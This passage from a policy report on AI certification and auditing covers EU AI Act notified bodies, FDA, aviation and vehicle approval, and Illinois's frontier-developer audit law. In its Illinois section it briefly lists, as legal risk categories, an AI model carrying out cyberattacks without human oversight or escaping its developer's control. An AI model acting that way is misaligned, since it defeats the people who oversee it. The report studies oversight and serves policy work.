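| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that some AI Act duties can be limited |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses |
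| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for existing product-law notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products |

The regulation also closed a gap in how notified bodies assess products. Under the old text, these bodies had to examine the AI's technical documentation but not necessarily the company's quality management system. In one common procedure, for example, a notified body approves a sample of the design and the manufacturer then checks its own production. Jacobs and colleagues argued that this is inadequate for AI, because a system may behave unpredictably or get worse in use, and safety then depends on how the company detects and responds to the problem.

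The Commission's first proposal would have required an audit of the quality system but deleted the clauses about examining the documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the problem, since a notified body could in some cases approve the company without assessing the AI. The final regulation requires both the audit and the documentation review, followed by periodic audits. For the X-ray tool in earlier sections, someone outside the company should therefore look at the test results and at how the company responds when hospitals report missed collapses.

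#### Faster designation

A certifier can now apply for designation under the AI Act and a product law in a single application, if the product law allows it. A certifier that works under several product laws has to apply only once for designation under the AI Act.

Bodies that already assess products under existing product law can also start assessing AI before they are designated under the AI Act, but only if their original designation included a check that they meet the Act's main conditions on independence and competence. This makes sensible use of existing assessors, though a body with expertise in pacemakers may still have a lot to learn about neural networks.

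The regulation is unclear about how long this interim power lasts. The amended article sets a January 2028 deadline for applying but gives no end date for the power itself. A recital, part of the explanatory text at the start, describes the power as lasting 18 months from July 27, 2026, so it would end on the same day as the deadline. If the recital is right, a body still waiting for its designation would lose the power to assess AI about six months before the product duties start, when demand is likely to be highest. There is no such gap if the lack of an end date in the article means that the power continues. It would help if the Commission settled this well before 2028.

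#### Assessments for the Commission

The regulation makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of some systems. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (except AI in regulated products) and AI within very large online platforms and search engines.

If the mood software ran on the company's own general-purpose model, the company would apply to the Commission. The Commission would assign the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and could take the work away at once if the body did it badly. The company would still pay the body directly, but the body would have less reason to please the company than under the ordinary procedure, because the Commission would give it the work. This resembles the use of an assigned certifier described earlier, and might be worth extending if it works.

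### The notified bodies' warning

*Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reports Team-NB's October 2025 warning that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Team-NB remained concerned despite the extra year for products. In a statement on the agreed amendments, it wrote that legislators had left almost two years largely unused, and that designation might not begin until early 2027 because EU and national measures had to come first. Member states would then have to designate the bodies, and the bodies would have to assess the devices, before August 2028. Team-NB thought they were unlikely to finish in time and expected bottlenecks as the deadline approached.

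An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose designation starts in February 2027 and takes a year. A manufacturer that applies on the day its notified body is designated has six months until the August 2028 deadline. If the assessment takes nine months, the manufacturer misses the deadline by three months, even with no queue.

Team-NB's members have an interest in quick designation because it would bring them work. But they also know their own capacity better than anyone else, and warning that they may be unable to cope does little to promote their services. The interim power should help with medical devices unless the recital ends it early. Biometric certifiers have no equivalent because no earlier product law covered their work, and their deadline comes eight months sooner. The shortage therefore looks more serious for biometrics, even though medical devices have received more attention.

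### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics of the Act's assessment routes object that providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses. A company that sells software for ranking applicants, marking exams or scoring borrowers decides for itself whether the software complies with the law. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control involves only a one-time check of the quality system, with no equivalent of the follow-up audits that a notified body performs. The provider must keep monitoring its product, but no outside assessor routinely checks that it does.

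The second complaint is about the notified bodies. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for leaving assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. The Act requires these bodies to be independent, and the rules on refusals help, but in most cases the provider still chooses and pays its certifier.

Sending every hiring tool to a notified body would address the first complaint but give more work to the private bodies criticised in the second. To address both, the EU would have to pay for or organise public assessors, or private ones that an authority assigns.

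#### Scarce expertise

In a passage of the Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 125*, lawmakers accept that complex high-risk systems need an adequate procedure for third-party assessment. But they argue that the Act should limit such assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers' experience lies in product safety and Annex III systems pose different risks.

This is a good argument for limiting compulsory assessment at first. A laboratory that has spent decades testing lifts has no special insight into whether an exam-marking system is fair, and certificates from assessors who don't understand the system would mean little. The argument for keeping those limits is weaker because, as supporters of the Illinois law argue, expertise is unlikely to grow without demand for it.

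Under the Act, the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

#### Market surveillance and penalties

The other reply is that regulators can check a self-assessment. Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation, examine its system and order it off the market. The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises, and can also inspect premises and question staff. A provider that breaks its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

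These threats work only if companies expect to be caught. Suppose a provider could save €300,000 by skipping proper tests, and the fine would be €3 million. The expected fine exceeds the saving only if the chance of being caught is above 10%. If an authority examines one system in 50 and always finds the fault, the expected fine is €60,000, far less than the provider saves. The provider could also lose customers in a scandal, but only if somebody discovered the fault. New York City's complaint-based enforcement of its hiring law shows how low the chance of being caught can be.

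In June 2026 most member states had not yet finished naming the authorities that are supposed to make self-assessment trustworthy. They still have a year before the first high-risk duties start, and could use it to prepare random re-examinations of self-assessed systems, like those suggested earlier for private certifiers. The Commission would also learn from these checks how well internal control works, which it has to consider before it can require outside assessors for more uses.

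## Getting approval for medical devices, aircraft and vehicles

The EU has to find new assessors for most AI, but medical devices, aircraft and cars had regulators long before they contained AI. Those regulators have treated AI very differently from one another.

| | Medical devices (US) | Aircraft (US and EU) | Vehicles (US) | Vehicles (new UN rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its EU counterpart, EASA | The manufacturer | A national approval authority |
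| Usual standard | As safe and effective as an earlier device | Reliability that rises with the severity of failure | Federal standards, none of which tests driving skill | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
| Main evidence | Test results and a comparison | Development records that trace every requirement | The manufacturer's own tests | A safety case, audits, tests and reports from service |
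| Position in late 2026 | 1,614 AI devices on the public list | No agreed route for machine learning in the most critical functions | Robotaxis already carry passengers | Adopted but not yet in force |

### Medical devices

An American company needs the FDA's authorisation before it can sell most devices that carry more than a low risk. There are three main routes:

- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the law, is for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate.
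- **De novo classification** is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. If the FDA accepts it, later devices can use it as their predicate.
- **Premarket approval** is for the riskiest devices. The company must show, usually with clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

Nearly all AI devices take the first route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on an earlier version of the FDA's list, and 1,195 of them (96%) had a 510(k) clearance.

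To be equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show with data that the device is at least as safe and effective.

The X-ray company from earlier sections could use this route. In 2018 the FDA created a category for software that flags urgent scans when it authorised ContaCT, which looks for signs of a stroke. The category now includes tools that flag collapsed lungs, so the company could pick one of those as its predicate. The company would show that both tools move suspicious X-rays up a radiologist's queue, and submit its tool's results on labelled X-rays. It probably wouldn't need a trial showing that patients do better. But if it wanted the tool to clear healthy patients with no radiologist involved, the intended use would be new and the company could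 no longer rely on that predicate.

Comparing a new device with a predicate avoids reopening settled questions, which is sensible for a slightly better blood-pressure cuff. But the standard can fall over time. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first tool catches 95% of collapsed lungs, and that the test can't detect when a new tool is one percentage point worse than its predicate. After five generations, a tool that catches only 90% could be on sale, even though each tool passed its comparison. FDA reviewers can prevent this by also asking for a fixed level of performance.

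Urs Muehlematter and colleagues reported in 2023 that more than a third of the cleared AI devices they studied had direct predicates without AI. Reviewers cannot see from those older devices how a trained model goes wrong, for instance by learning to spot chest drains instead of collapsed lungs.

#### What is on the list

The FDA's public list of AI medical devices, updated on September 4, 2026, has 1,614 entries, the latest from a decision on June 29, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list*. The FDA finds these devices by searching public summaries for AI terms and warns that the list is not comprehensive, so the true number is probably higher. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a study of the list through 2025, which found that growth was concentrated in specialties that rely on images.

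Some of these devices make a diagnosis without a doctor. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The FDA authorised it through the de novo route in 2018. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, where it correctly identified about 87% of those with the disease and 90% of those without.

#### The clinical evidence

Few AI devices have evidence that good. In 2021 Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices and found that 126 had only retrospective tests, which use old patient records. To show why this matters, they trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital system. The models performed substantially worse at other hospital systems.

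In 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They found none for 226 of them (43%), and randomised trials for only 22. The companies may have given the FDA data that they never published, so this doesn't show that the FDA authorised the 226 devices without clinical validation data. But a hospital considering one of these devices can't see unpublished data.

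Recalls also provide some evidence. A team that included Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, some repeatedly, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can be as minor as a software update, but a better trial might have caught problems that appeared so soon.

#### Generative AI

The FDA has no separate authorisation route for generative AI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) states that by September 2026 the agency had authorised no device that uses generative AI or runs on a large language model. The claim about generative AI depends on how the term is defined, since *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) found more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data, such as a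 sharper version of a scan. The claim about language models is hard for an outsider to check because FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* will not label devices that use them until a future update.

A medical chatbot would be a poor fit for the 510(k) route. It has no obvious predicate, and it can answer a question in so many ways that no fixed set of images or answers would cover its behaviour. Its maker would probably need a de novo classification or premarket approval. The FDA's outside advisers on digital health discussed generative devices in November 2024 and generative devices for mental health a year later.

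The larger gap is in the definition of a device. The FDA's authority depends mostly on a product's intended use, so it generally doesn't cover a general chatbot that people ask about chest pain, even if far more patients use that chatbot than use one sold for diagnosis. Congress has also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided they can check its reasoning themselves.

### Aircraft

An aircraft's designer needs approval from the FAA or EASA before the aircraft can carry passengers. For large aircraft, both authorities base the required reliability of each system on what would happen if it failed.

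| Severity | What a failure could do | Acceptable frequency | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Destroy the aircraft | Less than once in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | Seriously injure or kill a few people | Less than once in 10 million | B |
| Major | Greatly increase the crew's work, perhaps injure somebody | Less than once in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly increase the crew's work | Less than once in 1,000 | D |

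For a pump or a valve, engineers can estimate these rates from records of how often similar parts break. They can't do this for new software, and nobody can test it for billions of hours. The authorities therefore ask for more careful development at each higher level. The usual standard, DO-178C, has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. The link between meeting 71 objectives and having one failure in a billion hours is an engineering judgement, not a calculation, though decades of safe flying support it. It also depends on somebody rating the severity of a failure correctly, which Boeing failed to do for the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

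#### Why neural networks fit badly

Besides tracing each requirement to its code, as described earlier, developers must trace all the code back to a requirement. Suppose a system must warn the pilot if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A reviewer can find the few lines that do this, and can question any line that serves no requirement.

Suppose a neural network finds the runway in a camera image. Its developers can trace the requirement "find the runway" only as far as the network itself. They cannot say which of its millions of weights serve that purpose, or rule out that some also respond to a straight road with white markings. The reviewer therefore cannot check for unwanted functions by tracing requirements, and testing is a poor substitute because nobody knows what to test for.

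The aviation industry accepts this diagnosis. SAE International's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why engineers cannot rely on existing standards for AI. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap.

#### ED-324/ARP6983

SAE International and EUROCAE will both publish the committee's standard, each under its own number. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, explains the draft. Under the draft, developers of the trained model and the software that prepares its data work to requirements for performance, data quality and the training process instead of tracing every line of code. The existing rules still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

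The first edition allows only models that learned from labelled examples, stop learning before they enter service, and cannot fail in a way serious enough to require a software level above C. A network that draws a box around the runway on a pilot's screen while other instruments guide the landing might qualify, but one that lands the aircraft in fog would not.

Level C seems a sensible place to stop, because testing becomes practical at roughly that level. About 300,000 hours without a failure would support a limit of one failure per 100,000 hours, and 100 computers running in parallel could accumulate those hours in about four months. Supporting a limit for catastrophic failures would take the three billion hours calculated earlier.

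The draft also allows for a model sometimes being wrong, and defines safety as performance above a threshold. This is a change for aviation, where engineers normally treat a known wrong output as a defect to fix or justify.

The standard, ED-324, is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. The first edition leaves out security and human factors, and separate reports on those topics have the same target date. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

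#### EASA and the FAA

EASA sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 assists a human, level 2 works in a team with one, and level 3 acts largely on its own. EASA's concept paper gives guidance for machine learning at levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 EASA turned this work into its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, which was open for comment until February 2026. The proposal is generic, and EASA planned a second one to apply it to fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

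The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and has no legal force. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service, and proposes to start with low-risk uses and build up experience. It also tells engineers not to personify AI, so that responsibility stays with people. The FAA intends to rely on industry standards where it can, so the delay to ED-324 affects it too.

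A company could still seek approval for a neural network at level A by proposing its own method of showing that the network is safe, which the authority would judge case by case. But the company would have to spend heavily without knowing what the authority would accept.

Whether aviation is too cautious depends on the aircraft. Airliners are already so safe that waiting a few years for a standard does little harm. Small private aircraft crash much more often, and a camera that helps a tired pilot find the runway might save lives even if it is imperfect. The FAA already accepts less rigour for small aircraft than for airliners, which would be a good reason to approve such systems in small aircraft first.

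### Vehicles

#### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles under a section of the United States Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal standards and can investigate or demand a recall, but it doesn't approve models before sale. No federal standard covers how well software drives, so a company can put an automated driving system in an otherwise ordinary car without NHTSA's permission.

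States can step in. California requires permits for driverless cars, and it suspended Cruise's after the October 2023 accident described earlier.

NHTSA has more control over vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals, because many of its standards assume a human driver. In March 2026 NHTSA noted that consumers could not yet buy such vehicles. A manufacturer whose vehicle doesn't meet every standard needs an exemption to deploy it commercially. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new approach to exemptions, in which the agency first authorises limited operations and then widens or changes the terms as the system develops, much like the staged release described earlier.

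Oddly, a car needs the closest federal review when it lacks a steering wheel, regardless of how well it drives. NHTSA has also proposed to drop its requirements for windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear displays in vehicles without manual controls. That is reasonable in itself, since these vehicles have no human driver who needs to see through the windscreen. But fewer vehicles would then need exemptions, so NHTSA would have fewer chances to attach conditions when granting them.

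Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes. Before that, it learned about them from the news, the police or the companies themselves. From mid-June to the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, follow-up on crash reports had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. The crash totals do not show how safe the cars are, because they leave out how far the cars drove and who was at fault.

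In March 2026 NHTSA began work on a performance standard for automated driving. American law requires such standards to be objective, with tests that a manufacturer can repeat. Repeatable tests work well for brakes but less well for automated driving, because developers could train their software to pass a fixed test.

#### The UN regulation

Most other large markets approve vehicles before sale, and they now have common rules for automated driving. A UN forum adopted two regulations on June 24, 2026. One is for countries that approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 treaty. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

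The United States voted in favour, but the vote does not change American law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country is expected to start its own process for adopting the text, but can decline with a written explanation. The law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

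The 1958 regulation is not in force yet either. In its notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi. Under the new rules it would go through these steps:

1. The company defines the operating conditions, including the area, types of road, speeds, weather and light.
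2. It sets up a safety management system, which covers the vehicle from development to service, and auditors examine it.
3. It tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads. It must also show that the simulator is realistic enough to trust.
4. It writes a safety case, arguing from this evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk.
5. The authority assesses the case, and can ask for demonstrations or further tests before it decides.
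6. Once the vehicle is in service, the company monitors it, reports safety problems, and keeps the data that the vehicle records.

One of the rules is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the company has to argue that it won't. The rules don't set a maximum crash rate. In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

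This is reasonable because no list of tests could cover everything that happens in traffic. But two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. Under the 1958 treaty, an approval in one country generally counts in the others. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on an authority's competence also apply to countries that accept an approval, the United Kingdom's representative replied that they apply only to the country that grants it. A manufacturer could therefore look for the most lenient authority, just as a provider can look for a lenient certifier. The forum is writing a guide to interpretation, which should narrow the differences.

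#### "Careful and competent" in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation in addition to vehicle approval. To be authorised as self-driving, it must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. A statement of safety principles will guide the government's decision, and these principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

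The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that this is a higher standard than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. When an earlier government proposed it, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some critics thought it unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. Industry replied that nobody has defined or can measure a higher standard, and that a higher standard would go beyond the UN rules.

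Nobody has fully defined this standard either. The government's draft describes it through behaviours such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test for automated lane keeping, modelled on a driver good enough to train as an examiner.

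The government reasons that if vehicles show these behaviours, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This is the weakest step in its argument, because an examiner who watches a person drive for 40 minutes can assume many abilities that the software might lack. For example, the software might drive the same route perfectly but not recognise a child in a Halloween costume. The act partly compensates for this by requiring an annual assessment of how the authorised vehicles have performed.

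Results from the road are encouraging but aren't conclusive. The government cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States. The human average includes careless and impaired drivers. If they drove a tenth of the miles and caused half of the serious crashes, everyone else's crash rate would be about 56% of the average, still far above Waymo's 15%. But the distance is too short to show much about deaths, and other companies' cars may be less safe.

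The consultation, which closed on September 9, 2026, covered ten draft principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the principles to go before Parliament in 2027. Since May 15, 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless passenger services before the full system starts. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported on September 4 that no operator had finished even the first stage of the permit process in London. Uber and the British developer Wayve had begun carrying paying passengers there on September 3 under ordinary private-hire rules, which require a licensed driver in the seat.

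A city also cares about more than safe driving. The criteria for consent in the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) include congestion, accessibility and how the cars deal with emergency services.

### Where the three sectors differ

In the United States, a robotaxi can face less federal review before sale than an AI triage tool for X-rays or an AI system in an aircraft, even though it has no driver to correct the AI. A radiologist still reads the X-rays that the triage tool doesn't flag, and a pilot can look out of the window.

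The explanation is mostly historical. American law split road safety between the federal government, which regulates vehicles, and the states, which test and license drivers. An automated driving system is part of the vehicle but also does the driving. Self-certification against federal standards covers only the vehicle, and some states have no serious test for driving software. The UK's act is a better fit because it treats whether the vehicle is well built and whether it can drive as separate questions.

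The FDA reviews each device before sale, but usually by comparing it with an earlier one, so many authorisations can rest on rather little evidence about patients. Of the three sectors, aviation regulators require the most evidence and have approved the fewest uses of AI. Their approach would be hard to copy in full because it relies on an industry that will wait seven years for a standard.

### What could transfer to hiring, credit and welfare

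Unlike the medical devices that the FDA approves, hiring software needs no official approval before employers use it. Equality agencies mostly act after somebody complains. Lending comes closer to this kind of oversight, because bank supervisors can examine banks' models and American lenders must give people reasons for a refusal. In welfare, the government itself is usually the user of the system.

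A regulator's power to refuse approval is its easiest strength to copy, because a legislature can create it in a few sentences. But that power isn't much use to officials who can't tell a good system from a bad one.

Some of the expertise would transfer to an agency for hiring tools, though knowledge of engines or infections wouldn't help it judge whether a personality test predicts good work. The agency could grade uses by the severity of failure, require stated operating conditions, and ask for a safety case. It could also borrow the UK's benchmark and compare a tool with a careful and competent recruiter rather than an average one, who may discriminate. It should not borrow the FDA's predicate route, because if early tools are biased against older applicants, new ones could pass by being no worse than they are.

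Incident data are the hardest to reproduce. An aircraft crash is obvious, but when software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant doesn't know the rejection was a mistake. The employer doesn't know either, because it never sees how the applicant would have done the job.

Lenders have the same blind spot but can work around it. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 people, and the bank lends to 50 of them, chosen at random. If 30 repaid, the bank would lose money on the other 20 but have good evidence that the model is turning away many reliable borrowers. An employer could interview a few applicants whom its software ranked low, and a regulator could send in matched applications that differ only in age or sex.

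Welfare agencies can have caseworkers re-examine a random sample of decisions. Appeals alone are a poor guide to errors, because the people who most need the money may be the least able to appeal. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used simple automation, not AI, wrongly demanded repayments from more than 400,000 people. It ran for years despite complaints and adverse tribunal decisions, partly because the department responsible for the errors also received the complaints. An outside body with access to the files would have to do the checking here.

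NHTSA's crash-reporting order is probably the best model to start with. It requires no approvals and no agreed standard of good driving, and it has already led to recalls. A similar duty for hiring, credit and welfare would have to include random checks as well as known failures. Governments could impose it now, which would give any later approval body some evidence to work from.

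## Auditing the developers of frontier models

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars start by asking what the product is for and where it will operate. The developer of a general-purpose model can't really answer, because the same model may draft a wedding speech for one customer and rewrite the control software of a drug pump for another, and the developer may never learn of either use.

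A certifier could test a frontier model for one use, as with the X-ray tool in earlier sections, but the most serious worries concern things that nobody sells these models for, such as helping to build a weapon or breaking into computers without being told to. To test for these, the certifier needs a limit to test against, and few people agree on one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise, and that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

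Developers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models the company had on July 15. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published reviews of two parts of the report on October 20 and November 5. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which a certificate based on those reviews would not have covered.

Illinois has responded by requiring an audit of the developer, which is easier than certifying the model but answers a different question.

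### Checking the company or testing the model

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60%. The developer tests its latest model, records a score of 52% and releases it without the added safeguards. An auditor reads the test records and the approval, and correctly reports that the developer followed its framework.

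A second assessor tests the model directly and spends longer than the company did drawing out its abilities. The model scores 71%, above the company's 60% limit, so by the company's own rule it needed the safeguards. Conversely, a company that forgets to test a harmless model would fail the audit. Both assessors did their jobs properly, but neither has shown that 60% is the right limit.

Companies distinguish between auditing procedures and auditing outcomes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's framework that promised a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes."

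### What Illinois will require

Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an outside audit, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the earlier laws generally rely on documents the developers write themselves. The details are in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

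#### Who needs an audit

The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A bank that only uses someone else's model doesn't need an audit, however large the bank is.

The computing threshold is easy to apply but may become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can build models near the frontier with less computing, and the act does not cover a model below the threshold, however capable it is. From 2029 the state's emergency management agency will report each year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can lower the threshold.

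#### What the auditor examines

From January 1, 2028, a covered developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

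- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out most of the harms in earlier sections. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice is not a catastrophic risk under the act.

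The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The auditor checks compliance with this whole part of the act, which also requires a report with each new model and forbids misleading statements about risk.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any important deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. This assessment may be the most useful part of the audit, because an auditor could use it to report that a safety officer had no power to delay a release.

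The framework also has to describe how the company uses outsiders to assess its risks and safeguards. But the act doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing or require the auditor to test the model.

#### Who may audit, and what they may see

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer advice. It doesn't require the developer to change auditors periodically, and it doesn't bar an auditor's staff from taking jobs with the developer.

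An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules. As the law's opponents complained, there are no equivalent rules for frontier models, and their auditors are not licensed. The attorney general might therefore have to argue after an audit that the auditor was never qualified to do it.

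Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read these on its premises, and may forbid notes and copies. Some of these restrictions are sensible, because a leaked test of weapons knowledge could be dangerous. But an auditor without notes would struggle to notice that two departments had given different accounts of the same decision. The act also mentions only materials, not interviews with staff, which Chiodo thought auditors need most, so a careful auditor should write interviews into the contract.

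#### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of information it removed and why.

The act doesn't make clear whether the state can see the full report. One clause gives the attorney general access on request "with redactions". Another exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that the state may hold them. The legislature should clarify this before 2028, because an attorney general who sees only the developer's redacted version will find it hard to enforce the act.

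A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold, but only 0.006% for one with $50 billion in revenue. The larger company would probably worry more about a damaging audit report than about the fine.

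The penalties may also discourage clear commitments. A company that promises to run a particular test every three months can be fined for missing one, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate".

The first audits may take a while to appear. The duty to hire an auditor starts on the same day as the duty to have a framework or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor who began in January 2028 would have only a few weeks of compliance with the Illinois requirements to examine.

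### The EU, the White House and Congress

| | Position in December 2026 | What outsiders would examine | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Whether the company follows its framework, and its internal controls | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer |
| EU | Law in force, scoring of evaluators still a proposal | The risks of the model | Evaluators who meet criteria that the AI Office is drafting |
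| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Whether the company's controls work | Not defined |
| Federal bills | Not enacted | The model, with a power to block it | Mainly government |

The EU's rules come closer to testing the model. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks, and the accompanying code of practice gives outside evaluators a role. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on October 21, 2026, describes a proposal for scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They should know how to evaluate a model, know the field in question, such as biology or cybersecurity, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

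The AI Office presented the proposal in July to experts from 19 organisations, who generally liked it but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The Office says its views may change, but the proposal is more specific than anything Illinois has. A score also suits a young field better than a pass, because it could show that an evaluator is excellent on cyberattacks but weak on biology.

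Six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) critically summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

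The accord asks for outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In her example, a firm helps design a developer's controls, agrees to examine only some of them, and then reports favourably. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but she seems right that the accord leaves this gap.

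Three proposals in Congress would give the job to the government. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards.
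- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

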